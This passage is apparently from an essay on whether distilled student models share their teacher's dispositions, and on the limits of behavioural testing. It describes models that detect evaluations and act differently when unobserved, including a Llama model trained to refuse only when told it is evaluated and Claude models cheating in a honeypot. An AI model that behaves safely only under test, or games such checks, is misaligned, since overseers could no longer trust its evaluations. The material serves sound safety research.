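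Ordinary usage of the word "disposition" may not settle who is right. For practical purposes, a developer can instead ask whether anyone will do something that removes the mask. If the weights will stay fixed and users can only send prompts, a tendency that no prompt reveals will never cause harm. If people will train the model further, the difference between a masked tendency and an absent one could matter a great deal.

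### Dispositions as response functions

Philosophers usually discuss dispositions that an object either has or lacks. Voudouris and colleagues offer an account better suited to measurement, in which a disposition is a relation between the context and the probability of a behaviour. They write it as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ stands for the features of the context that affect it, and $\theta$ for the relevant properties of the system. To measure a disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies $\pi$ and records how the probability of $v$ changes. The resulting curve or surface is the response function.

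They distinguish capabilities from propensities by which features of the context matter. A capability varies with the demands of the task, which for arithmetic might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. A propensity varies with incentives. The probability that a model gives forbidden advice might depend on whether the user offers a moral justification or seems desperate, and on whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. These features don't make the advice harder to produce, but they may make the model more or less likely to give it.

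Models with different response functions can get the same test score. Suppose an arithmetic test is half two-step problems and half eight-step problems. The teacher solves 98% of the short problems and 42% of the long ones, while the student solves 80% and 60%. Both score 70%, but they have different arithmetical capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score to taking the temperature of tea by dipping in a piece of chocolate, a hand and several unlabelled tubes of liquid, then reporting that five of eight indicators responded, a number that rises with the temperature but isn't a temperature itself.

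They also require a disposition to have a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and properties of the context together cause the behaviour. A statistical regularity isn't enough. But they claim that an evaluator need only find evidence that the causal relation exists, without knowing the mechanism. People could find out how hard to hit a glass to break it long before anyone understood molecular bonds. Similarly, an evaluator can find the number of steps at which a model's arithmetic begins to fail without knowing why.

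This is convincing for the range of contexts that the evaluator has tested, but less so for predicting behaviour in contexts too dangerous to test, which is the main use Voudouris and colleagues want to make of response functions. They compare such predictions to engineers estimating a material's strength without breaking it. But engineers have good theories of how materials fail, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable theory yet identifies which features of context matter for AI systems. Two models with the same curve over the tested range might have quite different curves beyond it. Knowing that the same mechanism produced both curves would give the developer some reason to expect them to keep matching beyond that range.

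### Behavioural accounts of traits and capabilities

Some accounts ask for less than Voudouris and colleagues do. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits such as truthfulness purely by patterns of behaviour, and deliberately leave internal states out. A measure $m$ assigns a score to a set of contexts and responses, for example the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. Repeating this with new samples gives a distribution of scores. The model consistently has the trait $s$ to the extent that the mean squared deviation

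$$E\big[(m - s)^2\big]$$

is small. Suppose one model's scores alternate between 89% and 91%, and another's between 80% and 100%. Both average 90%, but the squared deviation from 90 is 1 for the first model and 100 for the second, so the first has the trait much more consistently.

These traits are relative to a distribution of inputs, so a trait can be stable in one kind of context and not in another. Ward and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, now an old model, illustrate this. They placed ten earlier questions and answers in the context before asking new ones. When most of the earlier answers were untruthful, GPT-4 was about as truthful on average but less consistent. When they put in a longer run of untruthful answers, its new answers came to resemble them. But on a test of harmful requests, it behaved about the same whatever the earlier answers were like.

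On this account, a student shares its teacher's truthfulness on a set of inputs if their scores on those inputs have the same distribution. This lets us compare the models without deciding whether either really values the truth. But the claim covers only those inputs, and Ward and colleagues warn that the consistency they observed may not extend to others. A shared trait in their sense is therefore closer to test-equivalence than to a shared disposition.

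Behavioural definitions can be more discriminating than this suggests. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intentions, which seem thoroughly internal. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance. Under their test, the model intended the user to make the call if it changes its advice, perhaps to taking an aspirin, when told that an ambulance is already coming. The test uses only outputs, but it compares them across a deliberate change in the situation.

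Harding and Sharadin use a similar comparison to define capabilities. For them, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at that task. They test whether an output is directed at the task by checking that it changes when the experimenter alters something relevant and stays the same when the alteration is irrelevant. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". A student that had only memorized its teacher's answers would usually fail to adjust to the relevant change. Unlike Ward and colleagues, Harding and Sharadin accept that outputs may not be enough to identify a capability. Their test can't separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and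 they think researchers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal computation.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, and treat this as the same as identifying it by the function it computes. This raises a difficulty for distillation, because networks with different parameters can compute the same function. If the function is what identifies a model, a student that computes the same function as its teacher is the same model, and trivially shares all its capabilities. If the parameters matter too, the student and teacher are two models, and it makes sense to ask whether they differ in some way that doesn't show up in their outputs.

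### Three readings of a shared disposition

Given these accounts, the claim that a student shares its teacher's disposition could mean several things.

- On the behavioural reading, the two models have the same response function. The probability of the behaviour is the same for both in every context to which the disposition applies.
- On the causal reading, the behaviour also has the same causal basis in both models, so that similar internal properties produce it.
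- On the intervention reading, the two models continue to behave alike when someone makes the same change to each, such as training both on the same new data.

The behavioural reading fits a view that Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson defended in 1982. One object may be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure and another because of weak bonds between its molecules. They argued that the two have the same disposition, because being fragile is just having some property that makes the object break when struck. David Armstrong instead identified each disposition with its causal basis. On his view, objects with different bases would have different properties, even if people call both fragile. Voudouris and colleagues seem closer to Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, since they want to compare the dispositions of different systems, and they say that different materials can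 be more or less fragile.

### A lookup table

In a 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person for that long. Block argued that it would not be intelligent, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

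A version of this machine could serve as a perfect student. It would be a table that lists the teacher's next-token probabilities for every context the teacher can process. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{5000}$ contexts of exactly 1,000 tokens. But the table is logically possible, and that is enough to test a definition.

The table has all of the teacher's response functions, so the two share their dispositions on the behavioural reading, but not on the causal one. The teacher presumably refuses many differently worded requests for bomb instructions because of something it detects in all of them, while the table refuses each one because of a separate, independent row.

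Harding and Sharadin discuss a smaller version of this case, a man who identifies forged Ming vases from memory. If he has memorized only the vases in the test, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. If he has memorized every Ming vase, they think it fair to say that he can. By that standard, the table has the teacher's capabilities. This need not conflict with Block's conclusion, because it may be that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers and refusing a request does not.

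The table and the teacher also differ under the intervention reading. Rewriting one row of the table changes its output in only one context, whereas training a neural network on a few hundred examples usually also changes its answers to many similar prompts. If a developer trained both systems to refuse some examples of a newly discovered kind of dangerous request, the teacher would probably learn to refuse other requests of that kind, while the table would learn to refuse only those examples.

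### A model that detects tests

Suppose the teacher complies with 1% of harmful requests whatever the situation. The student also complies with 1% when there are signs of a test, but with 20% when there are none. Researchers call this sort of dependence "evaluation awareness". If every test contains such signs, the two models will be test-equivalent.

On the behavioural reading, the student and teacher nevertheless have different propensities. Voudouris and colleagues include cues about oversight among the features in $\pi$, so the student's response function has a step where the teacher's is flat. The argument's second premise fails here, because agreement on the tests did not show agreement in the other conditions that matter. The third premise is unaffected, because a student with full behavioural equivalence to this teacher would also comply with 1% of requests when there were no signs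 of a test.

One could describe the student as an incautious model that mimics caution during tests, or as a model with a genuine disposition to refuse when it detects a test. Choi would presumably prefer the second description, because the test detector is part of the model. But both descriptions fit the same response function, so we should expect the same behavior from the student under either one.

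The models differ on the causal reading even during the tests. The teacher refuses because the request is harmful, whereas the student refuses because the request is harmful and there are signs of a test. Harding and Sharadin's method could reveal this difference if experimenters found a way to remove those signs without changing the request. The signs don't affect whether the request is harmful, so a model responding only to the harm would keep refusing. The models also fail the intervention reading, which requires them to behave alike both before and after any change.

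But if the teacher also detects tests and the student has copied this perfectly, the two share a response function, including the step. The student has therefore inherited the teacher's disposition, although the developer may have badly misjudged it.

### The same outputs from different computations

Two networks might always give the same answers to addition problems even though one adds digit by digit and carries, while the other estimates the total and works out the last digit separately. They share a capability on the behavioural reading. Whether they share its causal basis depends on how finely one describes their computations, because both add but by different steps. At a fine enough level of description, almost any difference in weights is a difference in causal basis, and only exact copies would share dispositions. Anyone who claims that a student and its teacher have the same causal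 basis therefore needs to specify the level of description.

A very small example shows that two such models can respond differently to the same training. Model A multiplies its input by a single weight $w = 4$. Model B multiplies its input by two weights, $a = 2$ and $b = 2$. Both compute $4x$, so they agree on every possible input. Now train each of them for one step to output 3 when the input is 1. With squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - 3)^2$, the error signal is $4 - 3 = 1$ in both models, and with a step size of 0.01 the updates are

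$$w \to 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.99$$

$$a \to 2 - 0.01 \times 2 = 1.98, \qquad b \to 2 - 0.01 \times 2 = 1.98$$

Model A now computes $3.99x$. Model B computes $1.98 \times 1.98 \times x$, or about $3.92x$, so its output has moved about eight times as far. The two models started with the same function and received the same training, but they now agree only at $x = 0$. How far a training step changes a model's behaviour depends on how its weights produce that behaviour, so the change can't be predicted from the outputs alone.

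### Which readings full behavioural equivalence satisfies

Full behavioural equivalence is sufficient for the behavioural reading. Let $P(x \mid \pi)$ be the probability of input $x$ in context $\pi$, and let $v(x)$ be the set of answers to $x$ that count as the behaviour in question. The response function is then

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta) = \sum_x P(x \mid \pi) \sum_{y \in v(x)} p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

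If the teacher and the student have the same $p(y \mid x)$ for every input, the right-hand side is the same for both, for any context and behaviour. This assumes both run with the same filters, tools and sampling settings.

It also assumes that an observer could in principle identify $v$ from the text. That is true of refusing a request or giving a wrong answer, but it may not be true of lying, if lying means asserting what one believes to be false. Two models could have the same outputs on every input, including the same false sentence, when only one of them internally represents that sentence as false. On that definition, that model is lying and the other is mistaken. A developer worried about deception can either define it by outward behavior, as Ward and colleagues do with intention, or accept that even perfect agreement in outputs would not show whether the student shares its teacher's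 disposition to deceive.

The lookup table shows that full behavioural equivalence isn't sufficient for the causal reading, and models A and B show that it isn't sufficient for the intervention reading. A student that is an exact copy of its teacher, weights included, satisfies all three readings because, by Lewis's principle, exact intrinsic duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Distillation into a different architecture never produces such a duplicate.

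Which reading a developer needs depends on what will happen to the student. If its weights will stay fixed and the developer cares only about what it outputs, the behavioural reading is enough, and the third premise is true. That reading is not enough if the developer plans to train the student further or release its weights so that others can, because the teacher's safety evidence would then have to cover models that don't yet exist. Even with fixed weights, the third premise only helps if the two models agree in every condition where the disposition applies, which will include many the developer never tested.

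## What finite testing can and cannot rule out

The argument's second premise is that agreement on the tests shows agreement in the conditions that matter. Those conditions include every prompt users will send later, and the developer will have tested almost none of those prompts. How much the tests show about the rest depends on how the developer chose the tests and what else the developer knows about the two models.

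### Zero disagreements

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and checks whether the teacher and the student make the same choice on each, such as whether to answer or refuse. Both models always output their most probable token, so their choices don't vary from run to run. They agree on all 10,000.

Let $p$ be the true share of prompts in use on which the models disagree. If the $n$ draws are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ that makes this chance less than 5% is hard to reconcile with the result, and the borderline value is

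$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most $3/n$, which for 10,000 tests is 0.03%. If the student then handles 100 million queries of the same kind, this allows up to 30,000 disagreements. To get the limit down to one, the developer would need 300 million tests, three times as many as the queries themselves.

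The true number could be far lower, or zero. Laplace's rule of succession instead treats every value of $p$ as equally likely before testing and estimates the rate as $1/(n+2)$, which gives about 10,000 disagreements. But a developer who has just trained one model to imitate another has good reason to expect a small $p$. Laplace's assumption also assigns zero probability to $p$ being exactly zero, so under it no amount of testing could show that the models match perfectly.

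The $3/n$ limit holds only if the tests are independent and later prompts are drawn in the same way. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more information than 100 independent tests. The limit would then be about 3%, or 3 million disagreements. If the developer tested only in English and 1% of later queries are in other languages, the tests put no limit on disagreements among those million queries.

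Even a properly random sample can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100,000 has some unusual feature, there is a 90% chance that a random sample of 10,000 prompts includes none with that feature. Among 100 million prompts, about 1,000 will have it.

A developer who knows which rare prompts matter can test them separately. Suppose one query in 10,000 is about weapons, so that a random sample of 10,000 contains about one. If the developer instead collects 3,000 weapons queries and sees no disagreement on them, the limit on disagreement for that kind of query is 0.1%, or 10 of the 10,000 weapons queries expected among 100 million queries. This is a big improvement on random sampling, but it only works for kinds of prompt that the developer has thought of and can sample realistically.

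Malicious users are harder to allow for because they don't choose prompts at random. They try different wordings until one works, and then they may share it. A disagreement that affects one prompt in a billion could then come up thousands of times a day. Testers can search for such prompts too, and will often find weaknesses faster than random sampling would. But a search that finds nothing doesn't give the $3/n$ limit, because the testers weren't sampling from the prompts users will send.

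### What the training inputs reveal

Developers often take tests and training data from similar sources, so an input missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) worked out exactly what the student learns in a very simple case.

Both models are linear classifiers. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score $w^\top x$. A positive score means "yes". For each training input, the teacher, with weights $w_*$, gives the student a probability $\sigma(w_*^\top x)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The student starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent in very small steps. A step on one input changes its weights by

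$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big[\sigma(w^\top x) - \sigma(w_*^\top x)\big]\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket is a single number, so the weights can only move along the direction of $x$. If a coordinate of $x$ is 0, the corresponding weight stays where it was. Phuong and Lampert prove that, with fewer training inputs than coordinates, the student converges to the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the training inputs. This is the closest it can get to the teacher by adding up multiples of those inputs.

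Suppose the teacher's weights are $(1, 2, -5)$, and the third coordinate is 0 in every training and test input. The student learns $(1, 2, 0)$. It gives the same probabilities as the teacher on every test, so even the KL divergence is zero. But on the input $(1, 1, 1)$, the teacher's score is $1 + 2 - 5 = -2$ and the student's is $1 + 2 + 0 = 3$. The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 12% and the student gives it 95%.

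This example breaks one of Phuong and Lampert's assumptions. They require the inputs to have a probability density, which rules out a coordinate that is always 0. Under their assumption, $d$ training inputs are almost surely enough for the student to recover the teacher's weights exactly. In the example, where $d = 3$, no number of training inputs is enough, because the third weight is multiplied by 0 in all of them.

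What the student does with the missing coordinate depends on where it started. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a student with any starting weights $w_0$, which converges to

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P_X$ is the projection onto the span of the training inputs. If the student's third weight starts at 4, it stays at 4, and the score on $(1,1,1)$ is 7. If it starts at $-5$, the student ends up agreeing with the teacher everywhere. This is one reason to expect more agreement between models with a common origin.

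The linear example shows that two models can match perfectly on any number of tests and give opposite answers elsewhere. We can't use it to estimate how often real students go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Language models aren't linear, and a gap in their training data may not leave a gap in what they learn, just as Hinton and colleagues' student could recognize threes without having trained on any.

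The same mathematics partly supports the second premise. If two linear models with three weights give the same probabilities on $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, they must have the same weights, so they agree on every input. Three tests are enough here because the developer already knows that both models are linear.

### Machines with a limited number of states

Edward Moore found a similar result for a much broader class of machines in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input may change the machine's state, and the output depends on the state. The experimenter can only supply inputs and watch the outputs.

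A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a machine with a light and two buttons, labeled 0 and 1. In an hour of experiments, pushing 0 always turns the light off and pushing 1 always turns it on. The machine might have only two states, or it might have more and behave differently only when someone pushes 1 four times in a row, which never happened during the hour. Testing sequences of four pushes would show whether it does, but the exception might need five pushes, or 500. If there is no limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can exclude all such exceptions.

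With a limit on the number of states, a finite experiment is enough. If two machines have $m$ and $n$ states and differ at all, they must differ on some sequence of at most $m + n - 2$ inputs. To prove this, we group the states of both machines by their outputs, then split a group whenever one more input would reveal a difference between its members. If a round of splitting changes nothing, later rounds won't either. There are at least two groups at the start and never more groups than states, so the splitting must finish within $m + n - 2$ rounds.

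Suppose the fourth push of button 1 turns the light off. The larger machine then needs four states, and the limit is $2 + 4 - 2 = 4$ pushes. An experimenter who knew that the machine being tested had at most four states could try all 16 sequences of four pushes, resetting the machine before each one, and know for certain whether it was the simple two-state machine.

A language model that has a limited context and always picks its most probable token is also a finite-state machine. Each token is an input, and the text so far determines the state. The developer can easily reset it by starting a new conversation, but there are too many sequences to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of four tokens, and testing them at a million per second would take about three million years. In one year, the developer could test about 3% of the three-token sequences.

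Some methods can test a small machine without trying every sequence. They are still impractical for a language model, which may have as many states as there are texts that fit in its context, the same number that made the lookup table impossible to build. Moore's result is therefore true of language models but useless for testing them. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible and treats its own tests as proxies for behaviour in use.

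### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a single-author preprint, states the problem for safety tests in general. The theorem compares hypotheses about a model, each of which specifies how the model would act at every point in every possible conversation. It has three premises:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of conversations.
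2. The hypotheses include some on which the model's behaviour depends on signals correlated with being tested.
3. Two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour in the observed conversations and different behaviour in others.

The conclusion is that no behavioural test limited to those conversations can determine which of the two hypotheses is true.

The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies. The tester's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and so do the replies, since the hypotheses agree on the observed conversations. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under both, and so is any score computed from the transcripts. Collecting more transcripts from the same conversations doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses.

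If one hypothesis describes the teacher and the other describes the student, the theorem implies that matching on the tests doesn't guarantee that they behave the same everywhere. The assumption that two such hypotheses exist already contains most of this conclusion, and the linear models above satisfy that assumption without detecting tests. The proof doesn't use the premise about signals of testing, but that premise gives a reason to think that such pairs exist among real language models. Santos-Grueiro denies that the result makes testing useless or implies that a well-behaved model must be deceptive.

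A simulation in the same preprint illustrates the point with agents that cross a grid containing lava. One agent always avoided the lava. Another took a risky shortcut unless the grid had plenty of guardrails, as every test grid did. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The $3/n$ limit still holds in such a case, but only for grids with guardrails.

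Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, to behave this way. From roughly 1,500 examples, it learned to output a refusal label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a compliance label when told that it was deployed. It chose the correct label on every new prompt tested. An evaluator who always announced the evaluation would have seen only the refusal label.

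The switch usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. The model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Only one of the 1,440 prompts meant to indicate deployment produced the compliance label. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that test results are a poor guide to what a model has learned. But the result also suggests that an evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed something odd, though not necessarily the hidden compliance. The model only produced labels, and its training was designed to create the switch, so the experiment shows that such a model can exist but not that ordinary distillation would produce one.

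One of Santos-Grueiro's results is more encouraging for developers. A model can only behave differently in tests and in use if it receives some information about which it is in. Let $Z$ be everything the model observes, and let $R$ be the regime (test or use), with each equally likely. If $V$ is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two regimes, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

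where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and $R$, in other words how much the model's observations reveal about the regime. If it is 0.005 (in natural-log units), the model's refusal rate in use can't be more than 10 percentage points from its rate in tests. If that holds for both teacher and student, and their refusal rates in tests are equal, their rates in use are at most 20 points apart.

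So realistic tests can partly restore the second premise, but it is hard to find out how realistic they are. $Z$ includes the requests themselves as well as obvious clues such as odd file names, so the tests would have to resemble real use in content too. A developer can train a classifier to tell tests from real use, but even if it fails, a better classifier or the model itself might succeed.

### Evaluation awareness in 2026

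Recent measurements suggest that models often notice tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a safety evaluation with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The evaluation checked whether the models respected warnings they came across during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on this work, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

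All six models did worse in the evaluation than in use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will do better when tested. Success seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, it made no significant difference, but stating the right or the wrong purpose shifted success substantially in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap between evaluation and use is uncertain.

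Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes results from the system card (the developer's published report on a model's safety and abilities) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Internal readouts connected a belief about being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of how, or how much, the belief changed those choices. For the earlier Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the behavioural effects as modest.

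These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's because one method relies on what a model writes and the other on its activations. Both may miss cases. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that models recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

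The second premise depends largely on whether two models respond differently to signs of a test. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that even closely related models can respond very differently. In a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%. After the experimenter added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates fell to 53% and 7%, doubling the gap between the models from 23 points to 46.

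The author calls these results very tentative, and the two models are successive versions rather than a teacher and a student. But a distilled student might well differ from its teacher in the same respect. A smaller student could be worse at spotting subtle signs of a test, and might then behave like its teacher when the signs are obvious but differently when they are faint.

### The reply from induction

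A defender of the second premise can reply that these arguments would undermine every generalisation from evidence, because all evidence is finite and there are always hypotheses that fit it but disagree about everything else. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the others to be blue. The hypothesis that a student matches its teacher in tests but departs from it elsewhere looks similarly contrived. Training also favours some functions over others, so a strange function isn't a likely result just because it fits the data.

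The reply is right that underdetermination alone is no reason to distrust a student. The probability of the strange hypotheses also matters, and a small calculation shows how testing changes it. Suppose that, before testing, the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the student agrees with the teacher on every query, a 9% chance that they disagree on one query in 1,000, scattered at random, and a 1% chance that they disagree only when there are no signs of a test. The models then agree on 10,000 tests, all of which contain such signs.

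If the disagreements were scattered, the chance of this result would be $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.005%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of scattered disagreement falls from 9% to less than one in 200,000, and the probability of full agreement rises to 98.9%. The probability of test-dependent disagreement also rises, from 1% to 1.1%, because the result was just as likely under that hypothesis as under full agreement. Another million tests of the same kind would barely change either of the last two figures.

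Tests are very good at ruling out ordinary flaws, but they cannot rule out a flaw that appears only when the student isn't being tested. To judge how likely that kind of flaw is, the developer has to rely on the initial estimate of 1%, which should come from knowledge of how the student was made. If training almost never produces test-dependent behaviour, the right estimate might be one in a million, and the premise would be well supported.

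Santos-Grueiro considers this reply and rejects it because ordinary fine-tuning with a small dataset was enough to produce the conditional model. This is only a partial answer. The training examples in that experiment explicitly required different behaviour in the two conditions, so a model that ignored the condition could not have fitted them. The defender of induction means a student whose data don't favour distinguishing tests from use, and the experiment doesn't show how often such a student would learn the distinction anyway.

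The measurements of evaluation awareness are a better answer, because developers didn't set out to make those models respond to signs of testing. With these results, a figure as low as one in a million is hard to defend for a current frontier model. They are weaker evidence about a student trained only to imitate, which might or might not pick up such behaviour from its teacher's outputs.

The solution that training favours can also differ from the teacher. In the linear example, every student with weights $(1, 2, c)$ fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero converges to $c = 0$, the solution with the smallest weights. This is arguably a sensible choice, but it is wrong here because the teacher's third weight was $-5$. A bias toward simple functions makes the student resemble its teacher on new inputs only to the extent that the teacher is simple there too.

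Large language models often don't behave uniformly, because developers add special training for rare situations, which can create exceptions to a model's usual behavior. If nothing in the distillation data shows the exception, a student that prefers simplicity will probably not learn it. This is useful when the exception is a hidden fault, such as the secret triggers that Mansurov and colleagues trained into their teachers, but harmful when it is a precaution, such as refusing a request that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about a particular danger.

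## Models that agree on tests and differ on other inputs

The linear example proves that two models can match on every test and still give opposite answers on other inputs. We need experiments to find out how often trained networks do this. Some of the clearest early evidence comes from language models that never learned from one another. They were trained the same way on the same data and differed only in chance details.

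### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on natural language inference. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

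All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset that also supplied their training examples. The average pair gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples, although two models that each score 84% could agree on as few as 68%. As in Stanton and colleagues' control experiment, the models agreed closely even though none was trained to imitate another.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, if all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the first usually implies the second. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. HANS includes pairs where this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy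 ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the first sentence contained a phrase such as "by the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

The copies had fairly similar results on five of the six main categories in HANS, and even the best copy scored only 4% on passive sentences. They differed widely where some had learned to use word order and others had not. McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many equally good solutions, so which one a copy reaches depends on chance.

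Later work on the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used grammar and the copies that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights that perform well, separated by weights that perform worse. Stanton and colleagues saw something similar in distillation, where a student found its teacher's solution only if its initial weights were fairly close to that solution.

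### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in many other applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. This matters when those models behave differently on other data.

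They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so any model with the best possible score would have used it, and retraining would have produced the same fault. If retraining produces a different fault, or none, the failure comes from underspecification, because the data did not determine which fault, if any, the model would learn.

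D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different random seeds. All scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet. They then tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in more varied positions and settings. The average pair of copies disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the same categories. Some of this increase reflects how hard ObjectNet is, since the copies were right on just 26% of it and two copies can both be wrong but give different answers. But the copies' accuracy also varied more on unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated pictures, compared with 0.1 on the originals.

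In another experiment, closer to the question of dispositions, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times, then trained each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The judgments of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then compared how similar each model found "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two similarity scores was correlated with the share of workers in each profession who are women, at only 0.3 in some models but 0.7 in others. So models that were almost equally good at the task differed a great deal in how much they relied on gender.

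Choosing the copy with the best test score would hardly have helped. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the inference experiment, the correlation between scores on MNLI and on HANS was 0.07. Small differences in test score may not even predict scores on another test set for the same task. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on another.

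D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model, and not to its architecture or training method. A teacher's good result on HANS is therefore weak evidence about a student, unless distillation passes on the rule that the teacher uses. It might, because a student receives more information than these copies did. A teacher that uses word order may be less confident about some training examples than one that ignores it, and the student is trained to match the probabilities that reflect this difference.

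### Which cue the student learns

In a 2023 workshop paper, *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues tested whether matching a teacher's probabilities makes a student rely on the same features of the input.

They treat each input as the product of hidden variables, which for a photograph might include the shape of the object and the background. Let $z$ be the values of these variables, and let $g(z)$ be the resulting image. A model $f$ uses mechanism $I$, a subset of the variables, on that example if

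$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

In other words, changing the other variables doesn't affect the output as long as those in $I$ stay fixed. A model that recognizes cows by their shape still answers "cow" when someone replaces the field with a beach. Any larger set that contains $I$ also meets the condition, so the smallest such set is the informative one. Two models share their mechanisms if the same changes leave the outputs of both unaffected. This definition concerns only outputs, so it fits the behavioural reading of a shared disposition, but it covers altered inputs that an ordinary test would leave out.

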